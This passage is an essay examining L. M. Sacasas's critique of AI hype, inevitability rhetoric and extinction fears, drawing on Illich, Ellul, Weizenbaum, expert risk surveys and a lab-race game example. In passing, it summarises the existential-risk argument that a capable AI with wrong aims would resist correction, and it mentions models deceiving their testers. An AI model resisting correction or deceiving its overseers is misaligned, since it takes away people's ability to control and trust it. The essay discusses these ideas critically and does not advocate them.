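# L. M. Sacasas's critique of AI boosterism and AI existential-risk narratives

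## Who Sacasas is and what he means by AI

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an essayist in Gainesville, Florida, who writes about technology and moral life. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he has written often about artificial intelligence, including the common promise that it will improve nearly everything and the common warning that it may end the human race. He distrusts both, and in *AI as Christian Heresy* (2026), an essay for the magazine Comment, he complains that utopian hopes and apocalyptic fears create so much noise that it is hard to judge AI soundly.

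Sacasas mainly argues that people don't have to accept AI's advance as inevitable, that the great hope and the great fear about AI both picture the human being as a mind detached from its body, and that AI's present effects on its users deserve more attention than they get. He makes this case across several years of essays, so some of the links between these claims are a reader's reconstruction.

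### Career and standpoint

Sacasas came to technology through theology and school teaching. He took a master's degree at Reformed Theological Seminary in 2002, according to *L. M. Sacasas*, a profile by Cardus, the Christian think tank where he is a senior fellow. He later worked towards a doctorate at the University of Central Florida, studying technology and society with a focus on the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Graduate work took him out of the classroom for the first time in ten years, and he recalls in *The Tourist and the Pilgrim* that he started a blog partly because he wanted to keep teaching. He says the blog, The Frailest Thing, ran for ten years from the summer of 2009. Its name comes from Blaise Pascal, who wrote that only life, "the frailest thing in the world", stands between us and heaven or hell.

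He now writes a newsletter, The Convivial Society, and the Trinity Forum lists his forthcoming book as *41 Questions: Technology and the Moral Life*. He works as executive director of the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, which offers classes, meals and discussions from a Christian standpoint to people at the University of Florida. Its *Fall Programs* for autumn 2026 include his weekly class "You Are Not a Machine".

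Sacasas can fairly be called a Christian humanist. He holds that people are embodied and limited creatures, and that the world is a gift to receive before it is a set of problems to solve. In an interview, Sam Pressler's *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, he says this view rests on his "metaphysical and religious commitments", though he adds that Arendt, who was not religious, also spoke of the world as a gift. He also explains that he turned to the study of technology as a theology student because he wanted to know why people so often fail to live by what they profess. The sociologist Craig Gay persuaded him that economic, political and technological habits shape people before they have reasoned about anything. This led to his interest in formation, the gradual shaping of a person's perception, habits, skills and desires.

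Sacasas does not build or test AI systems. He draws mostly on other people's books, reports from teachers and office workers, and his own experience, and he usually says when a point is anecdotal. He told Pressler that he prefers raising questions to supplying answers, because the rush to an answer is part of what he objects to. His work is therefore more useful for thinking about what a tool is for than for predicting what the next model will be able to do.

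### Conviviality and technique

The newsletter's title combines the titles of *Tools for Conviviality*, by the Catholic priest and social critic Ivan Illich, and *The Technological Society*, by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul.

Illich used "conviviality" to mean free and creative dealings among people, supported by tools of human scale. In *Tools for conviviality*, Illich (1973) describes a society where "modern technologies serve politically interrelated individuals rather than managers". He counted institutions such as schools and hospitals as tools. He objected to machines and institutions that had grown too large, but he did not want to abolish either. In *The Skill of Hospitality*, an essay on Illich, Sacasas explains the idea of a "second watershed", a threshold of size or complexity past which an institution "first frustrates the end for which it was originally designed" and then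 begins to do harm.

School was one of Illich's main examples. Schools begin by helping people learn, but as schooling spreads, people come to equate learning with attendance and competence with a diploma. Knowledge gained in other ways no longer counts, and people with diplomas need higher ones to stand out. Sacasas notes that some occupations now require a master's degree. By this stage, people need the institution's permission to use abilities they might have gained without it, and they have lost some confidence that they can learn on their own.

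Sacasas's own example is satellite navigation, which makes each trip smoother but eventually leaves many drivers unable to cross their own town unaided. A map and compass also help a traveller, but using them requires skill and develops it. In *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, Josh Brake turns Illich's concern into a test for AI, asking whether the user controls the tool or the tool, and through it the tool's maker, controls the user.

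The threshold is the weak spot in this argument. Illich believed that each kind of tool has a natural scale, but it is much easier to see that an institution has outgrown its scale than to say beforehand where the limit is. The threshold also varies from person to person. Someone who could never read a map has gained an ability from satellite navigation and lost very little.

Ellul's word "technique" means the drive to find the most efficient method in every field of life. It covers machines, but also ways of running an office or an election campaign. Moral and political questions gradually become questions of efficiency. To rank two ways of doing something, people choose a common measure, such as cost, speed, or test scores, and one option comes out ahead. Anyone who still prefers the other has to argue that its unmeasured benefits outweigh a visible loss in the figures. As competitors adopt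 the winning method, holding out gets harder. The question changes from "What do we want?" to "What works best?", which a specialist can answer without consulting anyone. The historian Leo Marx, whom Sacasas quotes in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (June 2026), similarly observed about "technology" that as people rely more on instrumental standards of judgement, they neglect moral and political ones.

*The Human-Built World Is Not Built For Humans* (2021) gives an example of this substitution. The US House of Representatives had passed an infrastructure bill with money for research on beacons that cyclists and pedestrians would wear so that self-driving cars could detect them. Engineers may well find a good way to make pedestrians visible to cars, but their solution lets everyone skip the political question of whether people should have to carry equipment to walk down a street safely. Sacasas pairs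 this example with a passage in which Ellul argues that technique has already trained the people who are supposed to master it, so they cannot judge it independently. If that were true without exception, Ellul could not judge it independently either. Sacasas does not ask for full agreement, and says he reads both men because they make him think more uncomfortably about his own complicity.

His 2024 essay "To Hell With Good Intentions, Silicon Valley Edition" applies Illich's ideas directly to AI. The title comes from *To Hell with Good Intentions* (Illich, 1968), a speech to young Americans about to volunteer in Mexico. (The printed text places the speech in Cuernavaca; Sacasas and Illich's biographer, David Cayley, place it in Chicago.) Illich praised the volunteers' spirit, then asked what unskilled young people who were strangers to the country could possibly do for Mexican villagers.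 He thought good will hid a form of paternalism, and he urged them to come to look or study, but not to help.

Sacasas applies the speech's criticism to those who would deploy "AI for good", putting technologists in the volunteers' place. The helpers' sincerity then matters less than whether anyone asked for the help and whether people can still manage for themselves after it arrives. He raised a similar concern in Pressler's interview when he asked of new devices in general, "good for what and good for whom?"

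The analogy works well for motives but is weaker on competence. Illich complained partly that the volunteers were useless, whereas an AI system may be very useful. A patient who can't reach a doctor has reason to want a medical chatbot, whatever its makers intend. The point about conviviality still holds, because competent help can create dependence at least as easily as clumsy help.

### The two camps

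AI boosterism is the promotion of AI as a broadly beneficial force that people and institutions should adopt quickly. Its rhetoric can be extravagant. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", a line quoted in *AI as Social Technology*. But boosters also have a serious argument, which is that human skill is scarce and expensive, and much suffering comes from a lack of it. If machines can supply expert reasoning cheaply, more people get good medicine and teaching, research moves faster, and every year of delay harms people. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* connects the Silicon Valley version of this hope with Francis Bacon, who wanted human ingenuity to improve the human condition. The writer Steven Johnson, a milder enthusiast whom Sacasas discusses in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, recommends treating AI as a personal researcher,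 tutor and editor.

The other camp warns of existential risk, meaning that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It also expects rapid progress, and it fears that developers may build systems that plan and act better than people do before anyone knows how to give them reliably safe aims. A capable system with the wrong aim would have reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from reaching that aim, and humanity could not learn from the mistake. On this view, even a modest probability of such an outcome justifies great caution, and some who hold it want development to slow down or stop.

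In a Noēma essay quoted in New Savanna (2024), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan observes that advocates of AI safety and advocates of acceleration disagree on almost everything. But both believe that a historic threshold is coming, perhaps soon, beyond which all that is recognisably human may dissolve.

Many people belong to both camps. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2023), Sacasas quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who often asked AI researchers why they kept building something they thought might cause a calamity. After some pushing, many told him they felt a responsibility to bring this new intelligence into the world. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Cal Newport describes technology leaders as having spent a period "cosplaying as solemn x-risk sages". Some of their concern may be insincere. But a person can consistently believe that a technology could cure diseases and could also escape control,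 or conclude that careful people had better build it first. An argument against one camp therefore does not automatically count against someone who belongs to both.

### What "AI" refers to

In the first item of *Apocalyptic AI*, Sacasas says that by AI he means "the present amorphous techno-cultural idea of AI", which people deploy, debate, fear and celebrate. He follows the scholar Kate Crawford, who in *Atlas of AI* reserves "machine learning" for the technical methods and uses "AI" for a "massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital". Sacasas shifts the emphasis from industry to culture. In a footnote, he adds that public discussion has treated "Big Data", then "Algorithms", then "Social Media" in a similar way before. He thinks people have in some respects been talking about the same thing all along.

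The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna draw a more hostile conclusion from the word's vagueness. In their book *The AI Con*, they call AI "a marketing term" that refers to no coherent set of technologies (quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR*). Sacasas keeps the word because much of what he wants to study is what people do with it.

In the second half of his definition, Sacasas describes the idea of AI as the consummation of the historical development called modernity. This is a contestable thesis. A reader who accepts it as a definition has already granted much of what he argues later in the same essay, that AI reveals the modern world coming to its end.

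By June 2026 he was warier of the general term. In *Do Not Resign From Life* he says he finds it hard to comment on "AI" in the abstract, and he cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, a response to an interim report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI, Bryson (2024) wrote that AI "is not unitary, and it does not act"; it is a set of programming techniques and digital services. She argued that asking what AI will do is meaningless, because the effects depend on where somebody applies a technique and how they design the system around it.

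She worries that talk of AI as a single actor, "like a monster from space", draws attention away from those the law can hold responsible, the companies that sell and run the products. She wants governments to ask how their own obligations have changed now that such tools exist. She also urged the UN body to embrace binding rules and set aside the question of whether AI is an existential threat.

Sacasas accepts the objection that AI is not one thing, but he sees recognisable patterns in how companies market "AI" and press it on the public. This fits with Bryson, since companies are actors and a sales campaign can have a pattern. His generalisations about AI's effects are harder to reconcile with her view. The same essay proposes that AI "as it is currently deployed" tends to demoralise people, with exceptions. Two weeks later, in *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*,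 he writes of automated processes, meaning chatbots and software agents, that "act for us and back on us". Later that month he calls AI an environment, drawing on Illich's late shift from tools to systems. He therefore uses "AI" to mean at least an idea, a class of products and an environment, and a reader has to check which one he means in a given sentence.

Sacasas's broad use of "AI" lets him treat sales pitches, school policies, software defaults and nightmares as parts of one subject, and connect them with older hopes for technology, including what the historian David Noble called the religion of technology. But it leaves out what a particular model can do, such as whether it can diagnose a disease or deceive the people testing it. Sacasas often does not need to know this. In *Do Not Resign From Life*, he grants for the sake of argument that language models can think and reason, and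 maintains that people should still think for themselves. He would need to know it to argue against the existential-risk camp, because their argument depends on what future systems will be able to do and will tend to do.

The same gap affects his use of "criti-hype", a word he takes from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Sacasas says that when he thinks about AI he struggles to tell apart hype, criti-hype, sound speculation and what is actually happening. If a company announces that its software will soon replace every teacher, and a critic answers that this will be a disaster for children, both assume that the software can replace teachers, which is the claim that most needs checking. The critic's response is criti-hype only if that claim is inflated, and finding that out requires examining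 the software.

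## The argument that AI's advance is not inevitable

One of Sacasas's arguments does not depend on what the software can do. Even if a chatbot could do a teacher's job, a school would still have to decide whether to give it the job. Since 2012, Sacasas has criticized writers who skip such decisions by declaring the matter settled.

### The Borg Complex

Sacasas coined the term "Borg Complex" in June 2012, in *The Borg Complex*, a post on his blog, The Frailest Thing. In Star Trek, the Borg are part-machine aliens who tell their victims that resistance is futile and then absorb them. Sacasas had just read an article by the journalist Lisa Miller on why technology is good for religion, and her tone bothered him more than her content. In a March 2013 primer, *Borg Complex*, he defined the term as a condition of technologists, writers and pundits who state or assume "that resistance to technology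 is futile".

The primer lists eight symptoms. One is making grand, unsupported claims for the technology, such as that nothing has more potential than online courses to lift people out of poverty. Most of the others are ways of belittling objectors. The sufferer calls them Luddites, treats caution as nostalgia, acknowledges a real concern and then ignores it, disparages what earlier cultures achieved, or cites history only to dismiss present worries. The legal scholar Tim Wu, for instance, compared city regulators who disliked taxi and room-rental apps to Ned Ludd facing the automated loom. The last two symptoms are in effect threats that everyone will have to adapt and that those who refuse face a bleak future. Miller wrote that religious groups that restrict and fear technology "participate in their own demise".

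Sacasas's first list had six symptoms. He added the two about culture and history after a reader sent him a remark by the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who said he did not care whether literary novels went away, since the novel as we know it is only 200 years old.

Sacasas says people with the "Borg Complex" may be thrilled, resigned or furious about the future, and may expect a utopia or a dystopia. Some have the complex because they believe that technology drives history, others because they have a product to sell, and others merely because they are apathetic.

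Sacasas admits that diagnosing the rhetoric of inevitability does not refute the predictions it accompanies. In *The Borg Complex Case Files* (2013), on The Frailest Thing, he quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly's forecast that automation will replace 70 percent of today's occupations before the end of the century, and he allows that "perhaps it may be so". He cares more about the attitude to present choices that such forecasts encourage. The distinction is fair, but it means that collecting examples of the rhetoric can't show that AI's advance is avoidable.

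In a 2021 talk, *Resistance Is Futile*, published in The Convivial Society, Sacasas offers evidence that a technology's success is not inevitable. In the early 2010s the software executive Phil Libin made a "firm prediction" that within three years he would not look at the world without augmented-reality glasses, and that being without them would seem "barbaric", but Google Glass flopped. To explain why people forget such cases, Sacasas cites the historian Thomas Misa, who argues that people see the technologies that succeeded and lose sight of the alternatives, so the path to the present looks like the only one there was.

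Google Glass shows that confident people can be wrong about a product, but it is weak evidence about AI, which has already spread much further than Glass did. Sacasas's better point in the same talk is that forecasts like Kelly's depend on economic policy, law, political power and changing values as well as on engineering. A forecaster who leaves those out treats the results of human decisions as if the technology alone determined them.

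Forecasts can also help to make themselves true. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues this about AI in *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast episode from The Maybe. An employer who believes that AI will soon do a job buys the product and reorganises the company around it, and the prediction comes true because people acted on it. The climate journalist Amy Westervelt (2026) gives another example in *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*. Her children's school principal, who has some say in whether children write, told her it was inevitable that humans would stop writing.

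Not everyone who speaks of inevitability has something to sell. One of Sacasas's readers pointed out that the physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom Arendt cites, thought technical devices might one day belong to people as inevitably as a shell belongs to a snail. Another told him that people do not control the process at all. Sacasas replied that he was "not unsympathetic" to this and didn't claim godlike mastery over technology, but that it would be a mistake to give up judgement and responsibility altogether. He claims only that people have some choice about AI, and that those who deny this make the choice harder to use.

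### Manufactured inevitability

Sacasas returned to the subject in December 2025 in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*. He observed that some of the people who say AI is bound to spread "lack the confidence you would think accompanied such conviction" and use their wealth and power to make sure it does. He calls this manufactured inevitability, alluding to Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's *Manufacturing Consent*.

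If everyone were certain to adopt AI, nobody would need to force it on them. But companies and institutions are forcing it on people, so they presumably either doubt their own prediction that adoption is inevitable or are using that prediction to bring adoption about. Once AI is on every search page and in every degree program, refusing it starts to look eccentric, and the prediction looks correct. A reader commenting on The Convivial Society compared this to John Stuart Mill's argument that if women really were less able, fair competition would keep them out of the professions without a rule.

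The inference has a gap. A company that is sure people will use AI may still push its own product because it is quite unsure they will choose it. A university may make a subject compulsory because it expects a change and wants all its students to be prepared. We can't tell from compulsion alone which motive is at work, so the details of Sacasas's examples matter.

The phrase first came to Sacasas in June 2025, when he read that Ohio State University was "mandating the use of AI". Nolan's Fortune article, *Ohio State University is requiring every student to use AI in class* (2025), described the plan in much the same way. Ohio State University's *AI Fluency* describes a narrower requirement. Every undergraduate, beginning with the class of 2029, learns basic generative AI skills in a required seminar and takes part in workshops during the first year. A separate course, "Unlocking Generative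 AI", is open to all majors, but the university does not list it as a requirement. By January 2026, colleges had drawn up plans for teaching AI skills within their majors, according to Ohio State University's *Ohio State's colleges advance AI Fluency roadmaps for undergraduates* (2026).

Ohio State requires its students to learn to use AI, so "mandating" is fair to that extent, but this doesn't mean they must use it in every class. On the same web page, a member of the philosophy department says that "AI is here to stay" and that students need preparation for the new world now emerging. Sacasas could have used this as an example of his fifth symptom, the matter-of-fact case for assimilation.

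A decision by Purdue University prompted the essay. On 12 December 2025 its trustees approved an "AI working competency" as a graduation requirement for all undergraduates on the main campus, starting with those entering in autumn 2026. The competency includes using the latest AI tools effectively and adapting to later ones "continually", according to the university's *Purdue unveils comprehensive AI strategy*. The provost also asked each college to set up a board of industry advisers, so that staff can update the requirement each year to match what employers want.

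Purdue's AI requirement is now in force, with 22 courses that satisfy it and changes to more than 300 plans of study. In *Purdue's AI competency graduation requirement begins in every undergraduate degree program*, the university explains that most students arrive with some experience of AI tools. The initiative emphasises critical thinking, including deciding whether AI is appropriate for a particular task, rather than how to operate the tools. If the courses do this well, they could make students harder to pressure. A good test would be whether a student could pass by arguing, with good reasons, that some part of her field should do without AI.

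Sacasas suspects a financial motive, saying that universities stand to receive substantial funding from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Purdue's announcement does mention partnerships with Google, Apple and the chip designer Arm, but it gives no sums and does not connect the partnerships with the graduation requirement. His suspicion may be right, but the announcement doesn't establish it.

His remaining example is the AI that companies add to search results and software updates, with functions "nobody asked for". He names no products, but most computer users can think of some. This example fits his phrase best. A university can at least say it is preparing students for work, but a company that switches on a feature by default makes the choice for its users, and its usage figures then include people who never chose to use the feature.

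Some people adopt AI much more willingly. Another reader noted that American clinicians adopted electronic records with the help of financial incentives, but are now taking up AI note-taking software certainly more voluntarily, and perhaps much faster, because they loathe documentation. Although the reader thinks they will regret it, since the software will bring closer surveillance of their work, nobody manufactured their dislike of paperwork.

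### Weizenbaum and ordinary courage

Sacasas argues that if people are choosing, then someone is responsible for the choice. He takes this point from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became one of his field's sharpest critics. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", meaning that people who believe it no longer feel responsible for what they build or impose. "But in fact there are actors," he added. Sacasas says that these actors have very unequal power, and that talk of inevitability hides the responsibility of the most powerful more than that of anyone else.

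Weizenbaum's remedy was civil courage, which he thought people mostly need in small settings, where they worry about their careers or about displeasing someone with power over them. He had heard a senior university officer defend a policy that many students and faculty opposed on moral grounds. "We could have taken a moral stand," the officer said, "but what good would that have done?" Weizenbaum answered that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. He addressed his call for courage mainly to teachers of computer science, but Sacasas, who isn't one, writes that he feels addressed too.

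A lecturer at a university with an AI requirement could act on this right away by saying in a curriculum meeting that a course is better without AI, though that may not change much. One of Sacasas's readers, who had watched colleagues reluctantly give in, doubted that individual acts of courage would add up and argued that collective action on policy would make such acts less necessary. Another reader described working with a large community whose sub-groups each set their own rules about which technologies to allow, so members did not have to refuse each device alone. Sacasas says little in his essay about how people might build that kind of support, which is a real omission.

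### People who fear AI and build it

The primer allowed for a gloomy form of the Borg Complex, and Sacasas found something like it among AI researchers. In the Plough conversation *L. M. Sacasas on Why We Are Not AIs* (2023), he recalled a survey, which he thought Klein had cited, in which the median respondent put the chance of some grave, possibly existential, harm from AI at about 10 percent. He said the obvious reply is "maybe don't build it". Klein had raised the same point, and many researchers had responded by speaking of a duty.

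Klein remarked that this answer sounded like the AI's perspective. In a passage reprinted in Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI*, he admits that his response was often that "these people are nuts". He wondered whether working so close to the technology had made them lose perspective, as he thought had happened to cryptocurrency enthusiasts.

In his newsletter, Sacasas set Klein's report beside the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony to the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers had recommended against a crash programme to build it, but by 1951 a much better design had appeared. He doubted that their 1949 report would have had the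 same tone if they had known of that design.

The newsletter places the two passages side by side without comment. In the podcast, Sacasas says that both suggest "almost this compulsion to proceed". I agree, but neither Oppenheimer nor Klein's researchers are quite claiming inevitability. Oppenheimer describes a temptation and the researchers describe a duty, and a person can feel either while knowing that he could stop. Oppenheimer's history also supports Sacasas's wider case, because it shows that eminent scientists had once advised restraint.

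The claim of inevitability appears more plainly in Sacasas's paraphrase of the premise on which OpenAI's founders started the company: "It's going to happen one way or the other", so careful people had better try to build it safely. This argument is serious, because if somebody will build the technology anyway, staying out prevents nothing and joining in might make it safer. But it depends on the assumption that somebody will build it regardless, and each new laboratory that accepts the argument makes that assumption closer to true. Sacasas says in the same conversation that OpenAI's release of its language models had started "a kind of AI arms race". On that account, a company that set out to make an unavoidable technology safer had sped up its arrival.

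### Why a race can be predictable without being inevitable

Sacasas thinks the logic of an arms race and of the prisoner's dilemma makes the rhetoric of inevitability worse, but he does not explain how. In this invented example, two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers are scores for how well each laboratory does, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
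|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If laboratory A expects laboratory B to hold back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it races. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it still races. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both holding back. An observer who knew the scores could confidently predict the race, but each laboratory was free to hold back, and the prediction holds only while the scores stay the same.

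People can change the scores. Suppose the two laboratories sign an agreement that takes 2 points from any laboratory that races. Racing alone now earns 2 points instead of the 3 for holding back, and racing against another racer earns −1 instead of 0. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other laboratory does. Repeating the game can also help. If each laboratory holds back for as long as the other does, one that cheats gains 1 point once and then loses 2 in every later round. Repetition stops helping if a laboratory thinks that one win will settle everything, as some people believe about superintelligence.

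The example shows a weakness in Weizenbaum's remedy. If A's director holds back on principle while B races, A gets 0, B gets 4, and the world gets the technology anyway. The director has still acted well, and Weizenbaum would say that this was the point. But stopping the race requires B to hold back too, which probably takes an agreement with penalties and a way to check compliance. Courage may still matter earlier, since somebody has to propose the agreement and risk looking naive.

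The example also counts against Sacasas's suggestion that the rhetoric of inevitability is the main driver of AI adoption, because the two laboratories race without believing that AI's advance is inevitable.

### People who want AI to stop

Many of those who warn most loudly that AI could cause human extinction reject the idea that its advance is inevitable as firmly as Sacasas does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. To prevent this, they want an international treaty that would stop governments and companies from building one, with monitoring of the most powerful AI chips and force as a last resort against those who break the rules.

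Their view also changes the two-laboratory example. If either laboratory's racing brings disaster to everybody, a lone racer no longer gets 4, and we can suppose that both laboratories get 0. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 0 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 either way, so racing never helps. On these scores, the danger comes from laboratories that don't believe the warning and still think they can win. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have good reason to persuade people that the danger is real and can be avoided.

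A month after the book, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *The Manufactured End*, the commentator Danielle Moodie (2026) likewise combines a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI executives are gambling with people's lives with an attack on passive acceptance of what tech billionaires call "inevitable". Fear of extinction is therefore compatible with Sacasas's complaint about inevitability.

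Even OpenAI has not always treated a race as unavoidable. In its 2018 charter, it expressed concern that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to succeeding first. Like the premise Sacasas described, the promise assumes that somebody will build the technology, but it treats racing as a choice. It does little to change the incentives to race, though, because OpenAI made it alone and would judge for itself whether a rival qualified.

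Sacasas's charge applies to companies and officials who call AI unavoidable while using their power to make it so. It also applies to builders who fear the technology but excuse their part in it by saying someone else would do the work. It would apply to a pessimist who had given up because they thought disaster was certain. It does not apply to Yudkowsky, Soares or the others who want a ban. Even if they got one, Sacasas would still disagree with Ohio State and Purdue, because a treaty against superintelligence would leave universities free to require the use of existing AI.

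## How Sacasas reads the fear that AI will destroy humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty because they expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. Sacasas has said little about how likely that is. He addressed the question most directly in the Plough interview, recorded in late March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Peter Mommsen, one of the hosts, asked whether AI systems are "going to kill us". Sacasas answered with the survey figure of about 10 percent, which he found "alarmingly high", though he wasn't sure the survey had asked about extinction. He also said that outsiders have trouble judging how much of the fear is real, because for-profit companies are involved and there is a history of "fears feeding into publicity and publicity into the bottom line".

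### The 10 percent estimate

Sacasas was recalling Klein's New York Times column *This Changes Everything* (2023). Klein cited a 2022 survey in which AI experts estimated how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median estimate was 10 percent for the two outcomes combined.

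The research group AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked some respondents a broader question about "future AI advances" causing the same outcome, whether or not people had lost control of the systems. The median answer was 5 percent, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The two medians are inconsistent, because the broader outcome includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. AI Impacts assigns the different wordings at random, as its *FAQ* on the surveys explains, so individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves. Still, the mismatch suggests that many of them had no settled estimate.

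The respondents also disagreed widely. On a third question, the chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", the median answer was again 5 percent. But Katja Grace (2022), who writes up the surveys, reports that 48 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more and 25 percent put it at zero.

AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2023. The broader question again had a median of 5 percent, with a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 respondents, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some people gave very large numbers. More than two-thirds of the researchers surveyed still thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Before the public event in the paper's title, held at Harvard, the median answer among attendees was between 40 and 60 percent, which the paper attributes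 partly to the kind of person who attends.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He has a point, since someone who has never thought about the question will probably give a small number rather than zero. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of how large the risk is, but they are better evidence that the worry is common among researchers. Researchers who answer an anonymised survey also do little to generate publicity for anyone.

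### Fear as publicity

Sacasas cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of fear used as publicity. OpenAI at first said it would withhold the full model because people might misuse it. "Of course, a few weeks later they released it," he told Plough. He suspected "a kind of publicity stunt", then wondered whether that description was too crass.

The wait was much longer than he remembered. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with only a small version, released larger ones in May and August, and published the full model in November. Nine months of staged releases look more like caution than a few weeks would, though they also kept the model in the news. OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, for instance to write fake news, which is a much smaller danger than human extinction. The example shows at most that a company can attract attention by calling its product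 dangerous.

By June 2026 Sacasas thought this kind of talk had backfired. In *Do Not Resign From Life*, he remarks drily that "loudly and frequently touting your product" as a world-historical threat turned out to be "a bad marketing strategy". He mentions viral clips of crowds booing commencement speakers, and a website where the reporter Karen Hao and her team map organised resistance to AI. Newport has noticed that leading AI executives now push back against gloomy claims about jobs, and he thinks the fear they spread earlier "might take a while to put back in its bottle".

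Sacasas is right to distrust executives if they advertise AI's danger while such talk attracts money and go quiet when it annoys the public. But some of the fear doesn't fit this pattern. In 2015, before he and others founded OpenAI and when he had no chatbot to sell, Sam Altman wrote that a machine might wipe people out "in an effort to accomplish some other goal". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this passage and also lists Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up his job at Google to speak freely about the risks, as putting the chance of extinction at 50 percent.

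Sacasas told Plough that he thought some people "truly do believe" that AI will destroy humanity. Publicity can't explain their fear, so he offers another explanation in *Apocalyptic AI*.

### From the immortal mind to the hostile machine

*Apocalyptic AI* is a list of ten numbered fragments, many of them quotations, and readers have to work out some of the connections themselves. Robert Geraci had already used the title phrase for a 2008 article, which Ruby Thelot (2026) cites in *The AI Apocalypse*. Geraci's article is about the paradise that futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected from intelligent machines.

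Sacasas relies mainly on David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997). Noble argued that modern technology and Christianity had developed together, so that engineering remained "suffused with religious belief". He meant his title literally, not as a claim that people feel a religious sort of awe at machines.

In his chapter on AI, Noble describes how researchers first tried to replicate human thought, soon hoped to surpass it, and then imagined an immortal mind that would leave behind the human body and finally the human species. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, called the brain a "meat machine" and the body a "teleoperator for the brain", and insisted that machinery could replace both. By the 1980s some researchers were discussing how to move a mind into a computer by replacing brain cells with circuits that behaved the same way. Sacasas points out the past tense in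 the computer designer Danny Hillis's remark that people still have bugs left over "from when we were animals".

Sacasas traces secular engineers' hope for such things to the Enlightenment, which he thinks kept the structure of Christian hope and renamed its parts. Providence, meaning God's ordering of history, became Progress. Heaven became Utopia, and Grace, the divine help by which people reach heaven, became Technology. He calls the result a Christian heresy because it keeps the hope that a person can survive bodily death but drops the teachings that human nature is given, that people are morally broken, that God saves them, and that the body itself will rise. He also suggests a lighter name, "(post-)Christian fan-fiction". He wrote much of this in 2015, before ChatGPT existed.

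He then describes modernity as an unstable mixture of respect for the individual person and a drive to overcome the limits of the human condition. The two commitments can work together for a long time. To take examples that Sacasas doesn't give, a vaccine serves both, but a manager who keeps removing human slowness and error from a process may conclude that it would run best with no humans in it. Sacasas thinks the two commitments are now coming into conflict, and that fears about AI are a sign of this.

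The last step in Sacasas's argument concerns why the fear takes the form it does. He says modern people have modelled the human being on "a disincarnate mind exerting rational control over the material world". In his view, those most attached to this model are now growing anxious that a man-made mind of the same kind will overthrow the human race in pursuit of "its own rationally optimized goals".

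Sacasas calls AI apocalyptic in "exactly one narrow sense", that of the word's Greek root, which means to uncover. He says AI is revealing the end of the modern world, not causing the end of the world itself. Modernity, in his view, has improved human life in important ways but become hostile to people in others. He insists that the threat "must not be understood ultimately" as the arrival of an alien superintelligence, because modernity was always heading towards "the eclipse of the human person".

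That last phrase could mean that everybody dies, or that everybody lives on in a society with no use for their judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares plainly mean the first, but Sacasas's argument fits the second much better. Mark Carrigan, in *AI as modernity's last stand*, was sceptical when he first read Sacasas's suggestion but kept coming back to it. He wonders whether losing control of AI stands in for the expiry of modernity in what he calls the mythology of existential risk. Someone who holds the existential-risk view might reply that he means literally that everyone could die.

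*AI as Christian Heresy* returns to Noble and adds a proposal about what makes people human. In Sacasas's own summary, the essay asks how we might find our humanity in "our distinct capacity to receive the gift of existence", and not in our capabilities. A cleverer machine would take away a person's worth if that worth depended on being the cleverest thing on earth, but not if it rests on receiving life as a gift. This is a good answer to people who fear that AI will make them worthless, but it doesn't answer the fear that AI will kill them, because they must be alive to receive the gift.

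### What religious ancestry can prove

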